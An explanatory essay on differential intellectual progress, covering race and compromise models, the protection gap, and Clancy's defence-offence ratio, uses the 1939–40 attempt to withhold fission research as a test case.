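# Differential intellectual progress: advancing protective knowledge ahead of dangerous capability, with nuclear weapons as the test case

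## What differential intellectual progress means

Differential intellectual progress means advancing knowledge that reduces risk ahead of knowledge that increases it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk, introduced the term in 2012, but the idea applies to any dangerous technology. A society that cannot choose whether a capability arrives may still influence what else it knows by then. For example, it could fund vaccine research while holding back work on more contagious viruses, or develop ways to verify the dismantling of warheads before any country has promised to dismantle them. Defenders of the idea call it positive-sum (it raises the total gain of all parties), because even rivals with opposing goals can do better when a dangerous technology arrives slowly and safely.

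### Bostrom's premise

The older version of the idea concerns only technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks, the risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He started from the premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. No ban would be completely effective, because there are too many independent powers and they monitor one another too loosely. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, and Bostrom thought this might be true for ozone-destroying chemicals. But he also had in mind tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, where a single violation of the ban could end humanity.

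People can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom advised "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies. In biology, this would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. He considered work that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country does it, in which case he welcomed it because it adds to that country's lead over its enemies. This exception is awkward because every nuclear power is likely to consider itself responsible.

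Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds the premise too dismissive of bans. He argues that locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. As a counterexample, he cites public opposition to nuclear power, which did not stop the technology as a whole but plausibly stopped or delayed certain kinds of it by making them expensive to develop, without a direct legal ban. On this view, the public partly determines a technology's commercial potential.

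Bans have a mixed record in Sandberg's longer survey of them, in *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to carry across borders. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has fared much better, though interest in such weapons appears to have been low anyway. Sandberg concludes that a ban has a decent chance when the technology needs large, costly and visible plants, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when small teams can do the work cheaply and out of sight. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. The survey therefore supports a weaker form of Bostrom's premise, in which restriction can delay a technology, sometimes for a long time, but somebody still has to use that time to develop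 protection.

### From technology to knowledge

Muehlhauser and Salamon widened the idea because much of the knowledge that lowers risk is not technology. They were worried about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid advance of AI to far beyond human ability. They argued that a good outcome depends partly on solving certain problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose when it is uncertain) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before anyone builds such a system. Engineers could delay all dangerous technology until protective technology was ready and still leave those problems unsolved.

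Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore recommended differential intellectual progress, which includes Bostrom's idea as a special case. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, quotes their definition: "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means that work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace work on capability, so that the first superhuman AI people develop is safe. The definition concerns relative progress, so a society could satisfy it while both kinds of research grew quickly.

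Brian Tomasik took the term further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), where he asked which whole fields a cautious society should favour. His tentative answer was that speeding up technology in general may do net harm, with plenty of exceptions, and that advancing social science probably does good. The humanities and the pure natural sciences could help too, though probably less for the same effort. He also wanted better institutions for cooperation and a more cosmopolitan outlook, by which he meant that scientists, voters and politicians should consider everyone whom their choices affect, including people who see things differently. (He would have replaced "risk" in the definition with "suffering", since reducing suffering is his own chief concern.)

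Tomasik admitted that this kind of sorting is uncertain. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets might help governments foresee dangers, but they would also speed up technology indirectly, and he wondered whether armed forces could use them to accelerate an arms race. Education in general also advances technology along with wisdom.

Some of what Tomasik recommended is hardly intellectual in the ordinary sense. Convergence Analysis later proposed clarifying the terms by treating the concepts as nested sets. Differential technological development is the smallest. Differential intellectual progress contains it and adds ideas that are not devices or techniques. "Differential progress" contains both and includes any lasting change that alters risk, such as the spread of democracy or of nationalism. The line between the last two is roughly that inventing the idea of democracy was an intellectual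 development, while getting a country to adopt a form of government its citizens already know about is mostly politics. By that standard, Tomasik's essay is really about differential progress.

The categories overlap in places. Bostrom later broadened "technology" to include institutional designs and scientific ideas, which makes them nearly the same. "Differential intellectual progress" is still the most useful term for nuclear history. It covers a theory of when weapons provoke an attack, even though a theory is not a physical invention, but it leaves out the ratification of a treaty, which depends on senators and elections that researchers don't control.

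"Progress" in these phrases means lasting change, good or bad. Lowering risk is not always good, either. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a technology that is very slightly risky but would greatly improve people's lives. Slowing it down would count as differential progress but might well be a mistake.

### Kinds of protection

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, returned to technology in the narrower sense and divided risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies a dangerous technology so that it does less harm. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives the example of equipment that captures the carbon from a fossil-fuel power plant. A defensive technology protects people from a danger without changing it, as a vaccine does. A substitute does the same job at lower risk, as low-emission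 energy sources do. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing, and Sandbrink and his colleagues find both "sometimes viable". They propose using it alongside other approaches to governing innovation. The peer-reviewed version, by Sandbrink et al. (2024), has the new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, in its title.

A coded lock that keeps unauthorised people from arming a nuclear warhead is a safety technology, and a missile interceptor is at least meant to be a defensive one. Methods of checking that a country has kept a treaty fit none of the three categories well, because they don't alter weapons or stop missiles. They let governments sign agreements that they would otherwise be too suspicious to sign. The broader term "protective research" includes these methods, along with any other work that lowers the chance or the harm of a disaster.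 Capability research, by contrast, makes a dangerous technology possible, more powerful or easier to obtain.

### Speeding, slowing and reordering

There are three ways to act on the idea: speed up protection, slow down capability, or change the order in which they arrive. Suppose that a dangerous capability is ten years away and adequate protection against it is sixteen years away. People would then face the danger without adequate protection for six years. This report calls that period the protection gap; Bostrom wrote of a "period of vulnerability." Extra funding that brings protection forward by three years cuts the gap to three years, as does an agreement that delays the capability by three years. Doing both closes the gap, and any further speeding up of protection or delay of the capability reverses the order, so that protection arrives first.

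Protective research can also teach people something about building the dangerous thing, and work on the dangerous thing can teach them something about protection. Both effects are called spillover. If the extra funding brings protection forward by three years but also brings the capability forward by two, protection arrives in year thirteen and the capability in year eight. The gap is then five years, so most of the benefit is lost. If the funding brought the capability forward by more than three years, the gap would be longer than it would have been without the funding.

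Convergence Analysis tentatively prefers speeding protection to slowing capability. People like technology, funding and access to knowledge, so restrictions meet resistance, and attempts to ban lines of research have had mixed success. Protective work may also have side benefits, while restrictions may have harmful side effects. Sandberg leans the same way. These considerations are reasonable but not conclusive, and Convergence Analysis concedes that they need more evidence. But slowing capability can help even when nobody yet knows what protection would look like.

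The order in which technologies arrive deserves separate attention because one technology can change the effects of another. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long-range sea voyages, which would have spared the New World its massive pandemics. He also imagines space rockets arriving before nuclear weapons, so that some people might already have been living away from Earth when nuclear war became possible. Neither story requires less technology overall. A government can also change the order by rule without changing the pace of research, for instance by refusing to deploy a weapon until its safety devices work.

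All of this assumes that somebody can tell which research is protective, and Nielsen doubts that this is easy. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class it that way. He also considers nuclear forces that exist so that a country can strike back after an attack. They can devastate another country, but their purpose is to dissuade anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks that whether they count as offensive or defensive may depend on the owner's institutions and doctrine, and on how easily it could use the same forces to strike first. He wants independent people to re-examine such judgements regularly.

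### Nuclear weapons as a test case

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. With enough of the right material packed together, this chain reaction grows into an explosion in a tiny fraction of a second. The material is the hardest part to get, because natural uranium contains very little uranium-235 and plutonium comes from reactors, so a country normally needs large industrial plants before it can build a bomb. A fusion weapon, or hydrogen bomb, joins light atoms and can be far more powerful. Fusion requires enormous heat and pressure, which a fission explosion supplies, so a hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb as its trigger.

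Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening an unbearable response. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out, so strategists care a great deal about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. If both sides have it, neither can expect to gain by attacking first. Nielsen's puzzle arises because a submarine that makes retaliation certain may make war less likely, but it also adds to the warheads that could go off through accident or error. In an arms race, each side builds more or better weapons in response to the other's, and both can end up poorer and no safer.

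Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons or their use but leaves some weapons in place, as with a ceiling on missile numbers or a ban on test explosions. Disarmament, which people often confuse with arms control, means reducing or abolishing weapons. The two goals can conflict, because someone who cares mainly about stable deterrence may want each side to keep a secure second-strike force, while someone who wants abolition wants those forces gone too. Both need verification, the technical and legal means of checking that each party keeps its word, such as seismometers that detect underground explosions or inspectors who visit sites. A government that shows inspectors enough to convince them may also reveal how its warheads work, so verification is a research problem as well as a diplomatic one.

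Muehlhauser and Salamon were writing about AI, and Tomasik mentions nuclear weapons only in passing, so the nuclear comparison does not come from them. It is useful because people worked on capability, safety and disarmament at the same time for decades and left long records of all three. For a particular danger, one can ask whether protection came before or after it, how long the gap lasted, and whether the protective work ended up improving the weapons. For newer technologies, many of the relevant events have not happened yet.

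Bostrom's premise, however, was about commercially attractive technologies, and he thought a ban would be hardest to enforce where they need neither rare materials nor large plants. Nuclear weapons have no ordinary market and need both. Sandberg calls this luck, since he sees no prior reason why household ingredients could not have set off a chain reaction. He notes that it proved impossible to keep the general secrets of the bomb but feasible to restrict materials, processes and key components, and that political pressure did more than law to hold back its spread. These material requirements make nuclear history a relatively easy test of the idea. Where efforts to slow nuclear capability failed, similar efforts will probably be harder with technologies that need less equipment. The efforts that worked may owe much of their success to the scarcity of the material.

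## Why rivals could all gain from it

Tomasik's argument for differential intellectual progress applies even to rivals who don't care about one another. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he argues that a race forces haste, that haste sacrifices things every side values, and that time and understanding allow the sides to compromise.

### Haste and compromise

In a race, each team is under pressure to build something that can win, even if it is much worse than what the team wanted to build. A team that stops to improve its design may lose to one that kept going. Tomasik was thinking of AI, but the same pressure exists wherever there is a large prize for being first. It is weaker where the prize for coming second is almost as large, because a team then loses little by spending a few extra months on testing.

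Haste leaves the winner with a poorer version of what it wanted, and it is worse for the losers, since the winner had no time to consider what they wanted. War harms both sides in similar ways. They use up resources they could have shared and may make short-sighted decisions, although Tomasik isn't sure how much of that loss is permanent. The claim that haste hurts everyone is most convincing for accidents, because no government wants its own weapons to go off by mistake. But a government may be quite willing to increase dangers that fall mainly on its enemy, so the claim is weaker there.

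Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, illustrates the value of compromise with a dispute over wild animals. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to eliminate most wild habitats because the animals in them suffer. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth 50 to each on average. With time to talk, they might agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If both sides consider this deal 60% as good as total victory, each gets a certain 60 instead of an expected 50. Both gain because they don't want exactly opposite things, and it takes some understanding to find out which concessions sacrifice little.

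Compromise often fails anyway. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always settle on terms that roughly reflect each side's chance of winning rather than go to war. But states don't have perfect information. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists each believe they have a 70% chance of victory. Each side then values a fight at 70 and turns down the compromise worth 60. They can't both be right, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so talking may not correct the error.

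Some parties would refuse a deal even if they knew the odds. Tomasik imagines someone who values an amount of resources M at M². To this person, half the resources are worth only M²/4, while an even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2, so they would prefer to gamble. He thinks such people are rare, but a government that sees half a victory as barely better than defeat would reason the same way, and wartime governments sometimes talk as if they see it like that. Offers of money can also make people less willing to give up something they hold sacred, though they may give it up if the other side concedes something it holds sacred.

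### A race between two countries

Tomasik treats "positive-sum" and "Pareto-improving" as the same thing, but a positive-sum change can leave some parties worse off. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In an example from *Moral Trade*, Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul cares about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done their part alone, and both are glad of the exchange, so it is a Pareto improvement.

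The difference matters more in a race. Suppose two hostile countries are developing the same dangerous technology, and each must choose whether to work fast or carefully. The payoffs below are illustrative, in units of whatever each country values, with country A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and only 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had both been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Tomasik describes the race to control the first human-level AI.

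If both countries switch from fast to careful, the total payoff rises from 2 to 6 and each country gains 2, which is a Pareto improvement. If only A switches, the change is still positive-sum, because the total rises from 2 to 4, but A's own payoff falls from 1 to 0. Proving to A's leaders that switching alone raises the total would not give them a selfish reason to do it.

Protective knowledge can supply that reason. Suppose researchers discover something worth an extra k to any careful country, such as a safety method that takes time to apply. Being careful now brings 3 + k against a careful rival and k against a fast one, while going fast still brings 4 and 1. Being careful is therefore better in both cases if k is greater than 1. If k is 1.5, a careful country gets 4.5 or 1.5, so each country's best choice is to be careful, even without a treaty or trust. If k is 0.5, a careful country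 gets 3.5 or 0.5, so both countries still race.

For the discovery to make care the better choice, its extra value has to depend on being careful. If it is worth 1.5 to each country however it behaves, both are better off, but going fast is still the better choice. If it is worth 1.3 to a careful country and 0.5 to a fast one, the advantage to care is only 0.8, which is not enough to change the choice. Protective research can therefore succeed technically and leave the race as it was, and some discoveries could even encourage racing by making haste less dangerous.

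Repetition also helps rivals cooperate. Tomasik notes that even an AI race with a single decisive finish has many earlier steps at which the parties can cooperate or not. Suppose both countries start out careful, but if either goes fast once, the other will go fast in every later round. If there is an even chance after each round that another will follow, they can expect two rounds on average. Staying careful is then worth 6, while going fast is worth 5, made up of 4 at once and an expected 1 later. If the chance of another round is only one in four, staying careful is worth 4 and going fast about 4.3. With these payoffs, the break-even chance is one in three. The threat works only if each country can verify whether the other has been careful.

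### The protection gap in numbers

Protective research can also help rivals without changing how either of them behaves, by shortening the protection gap. Suppose that throughout the gap there is a constant yearly hazard h of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The chance of getting through G years safely is exp(−hG), so the risk over a gap of G years is:

1 − exp(−hG)

If the hazard is 1% a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a 20-year gap carries a risk of 18%. If extra research brings protection forward by five years, the gap shrinks to 15 years and the risk to 14%. But if the research spills over, so that each year gained in protection also brings the capability forward by 0.4 years, the capability arrives two years sooner, leaving a gap of 17 years and a risk of 16%. The research is still worth doing, but spillover removes about two-fifths of its benefit.

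Partial protection also helps. If researchers can't shorten the 20-year gap but can halve the hazard to 0.5% a year, the risk over that period falls to just under 10%. In this example, a partial safeguard that is ready at the start reduces the risk more than a complete one that arrives five years early.

Nobody knows in advance how much spillover there will be, and some people have thought it would be overwhelming. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that attempts to keep military science apart from open science worked for perhaps five years, and that any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects would break down within about ten.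 Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if a technology that transforms society is close. The timing example supports him, since five years reduce the risk there by about four percentage points, but only if people use those years to build protection.

Experts can misjudge spillover badly. Sandberg describes Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber project.

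The example assumes a constant hazard, which seriously limits it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, follows Bostrom in distinguishing "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as switching on a new kind of machine, and waiting does not add to it. The formula fits state risks, but with a step risk, the length of the gap matters much less than how well people have prepared by the time they take the step.

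McAleese estimates that superintelligent AI would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if someone had created it in 2022, and that each further year of safety research might reduce that chance by one percentage point. A year of waiting adds about 0.003 percentage points of risk from nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters. By these figures, delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds. But the figures for AI are guesses, and McAleese adds that other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, may together pose about an 8% risk this century. If a safe superintelligence could prevent those disasters, a long delay would add more risk than the first comparison suggests.

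### Who might lose

More knowledge gives people more power to get what they want, which doesn't always leave everyone better off. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik imagines two Stone Age tribes, one that finds the untouched Earth beautiful and one that wants to develop it. While neither can do much, the preservationists get their way by default. If both tribes grow wiser, development becomes possible, and the preservationists can expect to be worse off even if they gained more wisdom than their opponents. Both tribes have gained resources, but they haven't both gained utility (how well things go by each tribe's own standards).

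Tomasik considers the example somewhat misleading, because unwise tribes might fight a war that the preservationists would lose. Wiser tribes could agree on modest development with safeguards for nature, and both might then do better than they would expect to from war. This is a good reply if war was the likely alternative, but it does little to show that a party that was already content and fairly safe would gain. A country that benefits from its rivals' ignorance is in a similar position.

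Tomasik's example of disaster shelters is harder to answer. Such shelters would help civilisation recover from a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. Many altruists support them because they want humanity to settle space. Tomasik probably opposes them, because he expects them to make space settlement more likely without making the settlers more humane. Suppose ten people work for shelters and one works against them, for a net support of 9. If better education then multiplies both groups by a hundred, 1,000 people work for shelters and 100 against, and net support rises to 900. The opponents are still about a tenth of the total, but a hundred times as much effort now goes into something they think is harmful.

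Whether all sides gain depends on how influence works. In an election, only vote shares matter, so multiplying both sides' votes by a hundred changes nothing. When volunteers or donors can build something on their own, the difference in absolute numbers matters, and a minority can lose heavily from a change that gives everyone more resources. Tomasik hopes that there aren't many cases like this. The claim that all sides gain is therefore safer for narrow protective work against outcomes every party dreads, such as an accidental nuclear explosion, than for education or wisdom in general.

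A more practical worry is that only one side will be cautious. Tomasik calls this "selective reflectiveness". If the people pursuing fast breakthroughs keep going while everyone else slows down to think, the thoughtful people are less likely to win. He thought it might be slightly worse in one respect if the United States slowed its technological growth and China did not, because he judged China to be more authoritarian and less concerned about animals. But he guessed that the speed of technological growth worldwide mattered far more. Most civilian technology crosses borders anyway. In military technology, he thought the United States tended to set the pace, so slower American work would probably reduce the pressure on other countries.

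Tomasik's last guess would be wrong in the game above, because a country whose rival has slowed down gets 4 by going fast and only 3 by being careful. The guess fits a different game, in which countries race mainly out of fear. Suppose that going fast against a careful rival brings 2 instead of 4. A country then prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. Reassurance could end the race in that game, but in the original it would only give each country an opportunity to get ahead. People who disagree about unilateral restraint often disagree about which of these games the rival is playing.

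Protective research is less vulnerable to this problem than restraint is. Sandberg points out that restraint works only if every group capable of developing a technology holds back, and that the more such groups there are, the more likely one is to misjudge the danger and go ahead. Having more funders helps protective work, because a project can go ahead if one says yes, even if several others wrongly turn it down. But Sandberg expects the approach to fail where the parties are in a zero-sum contest or believe they are. A government may think protective research takes money from its weapons or helps an enemy it would rather keep in danger.

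### Direction and speed

People who worry about existential risk usually argue that the direction of progress matters more than its speed. This is their reply to the objection that it would be simpler to speed everything up, since progress in general has made people healthier, richer and better able to solve problems. Human activity causes most of the dangers that could permanently change humanity's future, so general progress brings those dangers forward at almost the same rate as the means of dealing with them. In the timing example, moving both the capability and the protection five years earlier makes the danger begin sooner but leaves the gap at 20 years and the risk at 18%.

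This reply takes a very long view. People alive today would gain much from earlier medicines and higher incomes, and someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could reasonably prefer speed. Even on the long view, general progress helps against natural dangers such as asteroids, but speeding up all progress by a year avoids at most about a year's worth of them. McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural existential risks total about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. A small improvement in how people handle dangerous technology would be worth more than that.

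Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what happens if all progress comes a year earlier. If humanity will end on a fixed date, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher quality of the final years. If progress itself brings the end forward, for instance by leading to a fatal invention, people lose a year without gaining another. The essay does not say which kind of ending is more likely, but it points out that if speeding up everything is harmful while speeding up some parts is good, speeding up the rest must be worse than average.

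Tomasik goes further and suspects that slower growth would be better, because it gives people more time to adapt to each level of power. If people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the verge of building AI, they would have had to manage it with medieval institutions. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. But he is unsure, with good reason, because growth can encourage trade, and trade may prevent wars. Poverty could lead a government to disarm because weapons are expensive, or to cut safety studies as a luxury. Slowing everything down could therefore damage some of the conditions that make cooperation possible, which is a reason to target particular lines of research instead.

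Faster research might also shorten the gap. Clancy discusses a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies choose to spend much more on safety. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but society can afford proper protection sooner, so there are fewer dangerous years. In the timing example, if all research ran twice as fast, the 20-year gap would last ten years, and at the same 1% yearly hazard the risk would fall to just under 10%. But if faster research also doubled the yearly hazard, the risk would be 18% again. Speeding up all research therefore reduces the risk only if the yearly hazard rises by a smaller factor than the speed of research.

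Clancy has some evidence that science can respond quickly. Roughly 5% of new academic papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. By his calculation, specialists' forecasts in a tournament also imply that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% later in the century. The drop is consistent with science eventually catching up, though Clancy acknowledges that nobody knows how much of it the forecasters would credit to science.

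### When faster science favours defence

Clancy also offers a simple model in which faster science shifts the balance towards defence without anyone having to choose between good and bad research. New technologies usually start out expensive and get cheaper, so large organisations can use them first. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so groups that do tend to be small and have to recruit in secret, while defenders can hire openly and raise money from governments. Defenders are therefore likely to have newer science than attackers.

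In the model, the stock of capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of them is defensive and a share o is offensive. Large organisations can use a new capability at once, while small ones must wait T years. If A is the number available to large organisations now, small ones have A/(1 + g)^T. Clancy assumes that only small organisations use offensive capabilities, which gives:

defensive capabilities / offensive capabilities = s(1 + g)^T / o

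Suppose science produces defensive and offensive capabilities at the same rate (s = o) and the lag is 15 years. If science grows by 2% a year, defenders have 1.35 capabilities for every offensive one. At 4%, they have 1.80. Faster growth also raises the ratio when science produces four times as many offensive capabilities as defensive ones, but only from 0.34 to 0.45, so attackers still have more.

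The model usefully challenges the idea that general speed makes no difference, but it counts capabilities without accounting for how much harm each can do. A single virus without a vaccine could outweigh a long list of defensive inventions. Faster growth also gives small groups more offensive capabilities in absolute terms, even as the ratio improves. The ratio stays better only while growth stays faster. A brief burst of discovery helps defenders first, but attackers catch up after T years.

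AI could shrink the advantage by giving small groups early access to capabilities they would otherwise have had to wait for. If it opens up a fraction x of those capabilities, the ratio becomes s / (o[(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]). (Clancy prints 1 in place of the final x, but his algebra gives x.) If half of them are opened up, doubling growth from 2% to 4% raises the ratio only from 1.15 to 1.29, and if all of them are, the growth rate doesn't affect the ratio.

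In Clancy's main results, better science has only a small effect on risk. He assumes that an extra year's worth of science would cut the yearly danger from engineered pandemics by 0.26%, about the same proportion by which he thinks a year of science reduces ordinary mortality. But it would also make the danger start a year earlier, so it would have to cut the yearly danger by about 2%, about eight times as much, to lower the overall risk of extinction. Clancy still favours faster science, mostly because it improves health and income and because he trusts forecasters who consider extinction very unlikely.

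The model fits rival states poorly, because their weapons come from the large organisations that it assumes to be harmless. Clancy gives the atomic bomb as an example of a weapon only a large organisation could build. At its peak, the American project used about 0.1% of the country's workers and 0.2% of national income, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons. If two hostile states have access to new science at the same time, T is zero and the ratio of each state's defences to its rival's weapons is s/o, however fast science moves. If one is five years behind, faster growth helps the leader and hurts the follower. With s and o equal, raising growth from 2% to 4% increases the leader's ratio from 1.10 to 1.22 and reduces the follower's from 0.91 to 0.82, which gives the follower a strong reason to speed up its own weapons research.

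## Withholding fission research, 1939 to 1945

In 1939, within weeks of learning that uranium atoms could split, a few physicists tried to stop the sharing of research that could help rivals build weapons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, led the attempt from New York. He and his friends had no protection against a bomb to offer, but they hoped to delay its development, above all in Germany, by withholding results that other laboratories would need.

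### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A chain reaction continues only if each fission supplies, on average, at least one neutron that splits another nucleus. Some neutrons always go to waste, because they escape from the uranium or because a nucleus absorbs them without splitting. Suppose that each fission releases ν neutrons on average and that a fraction p of them cause another fission. Each generation of fissions is then k times as large as the one before, where:

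k = νp

The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, as in a reactor, and grows if k is above 1. When k is 2, a single fission leads to about a thousand fissions in the tenth generation and about a million in the twentieth.

If ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, were 1 or less, no arrangement of uranium could sustain a reaction. If it were 2, at least half of the neutrons would have to cause further fissions, and if it were 3.5, only 29% would. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, gave a reason to expect a high number. The two fragments of a split nucleus have a large excess of neutrons, so they might emit some at once.

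Szilard had been thinking about this since 1933, before anyone knew about fission. He took out a secret British patent on the idea of a chain reaction, and in 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, described Szilard as "half-crank and half-visionary" in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. The discovery of fission suddenly made a chain reaction plausible, but Szilard's colleagues had little reason to trust his judgement.

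### The appeal to Paris

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong nuclear physics group in Paris. In this first appeal, Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He made no definite request, saying only that he might send a cable in some weeks if American physicists agreed on a policy.

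Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He mentioned his own work on uranium but not secrecy. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, thinks this gave the French every reason to expect that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

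The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi had answered Szilard's first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to delay the Columbia papers after Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted him.

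On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington that was working on the same problem. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

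The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned delayed neutrons, which were harmless. Fission fragments give off these neutrons some seconds after fission, and there are too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he had studied the question and wanted to publish.

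Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of science. The French thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they needed to be first with their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie accepted the principle of an agreement but said it would have to cover every laboratory capable of the work.

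He had identified the plan's main weakness, which was that any one laboratory could end the secrecy alone. Sandberg sees the same weakness in restraint generally. For illustration, if six laboratories had each independently been 90% likely to keep quiet, the chance that all six would do so would have been 53%. A laboratory that expected another to publish also had a reason to publish first. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) praises the vote at Columbia, which kept the least worried person from deciding for everyone but could not bind the laboratory in Paris.

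On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French paper made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. The paper convinced many physicists that one was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

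Weart calls this a disastrous failure that nearly succeeded. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this difficult experiment at the time, so a pact between them might have kept the number secret for a while. But the German chemist Otto Hahn had already published the discovery of fission. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another after learning of fission. Withholding the Paris result would probably have delayed the German project by months but could not have prevented it.

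### Review by committee

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most American physicists kept publishing. President Roosevelt created a uranium committee after Szilard and Albert Einstein warned him about the bomb, but it did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940, an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

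In February, Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review*, which printed nearly all important American physics, to hold back his own paper arguing that a reactor would probably work. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his thesis. Withholding work does more harm to a young physicist who hasn't yet made a name, so Szilard suggested a special fund to compensate people like Anderson.

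In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on uranium-238, which makes up most natural uranium. Turner predicted that neutrons in a reactor would turn it into a new element that could also undergo fission. This element, later called plutonium, offered an easier route to a bomb, because chemists can separate plutonium from uranium but cannot separate one kind of uranium from another. Turner agreed to delay his paper. Three weeks later, however, the *Physical Review* printed a report by two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium, but hadn't seen the connection with fission.

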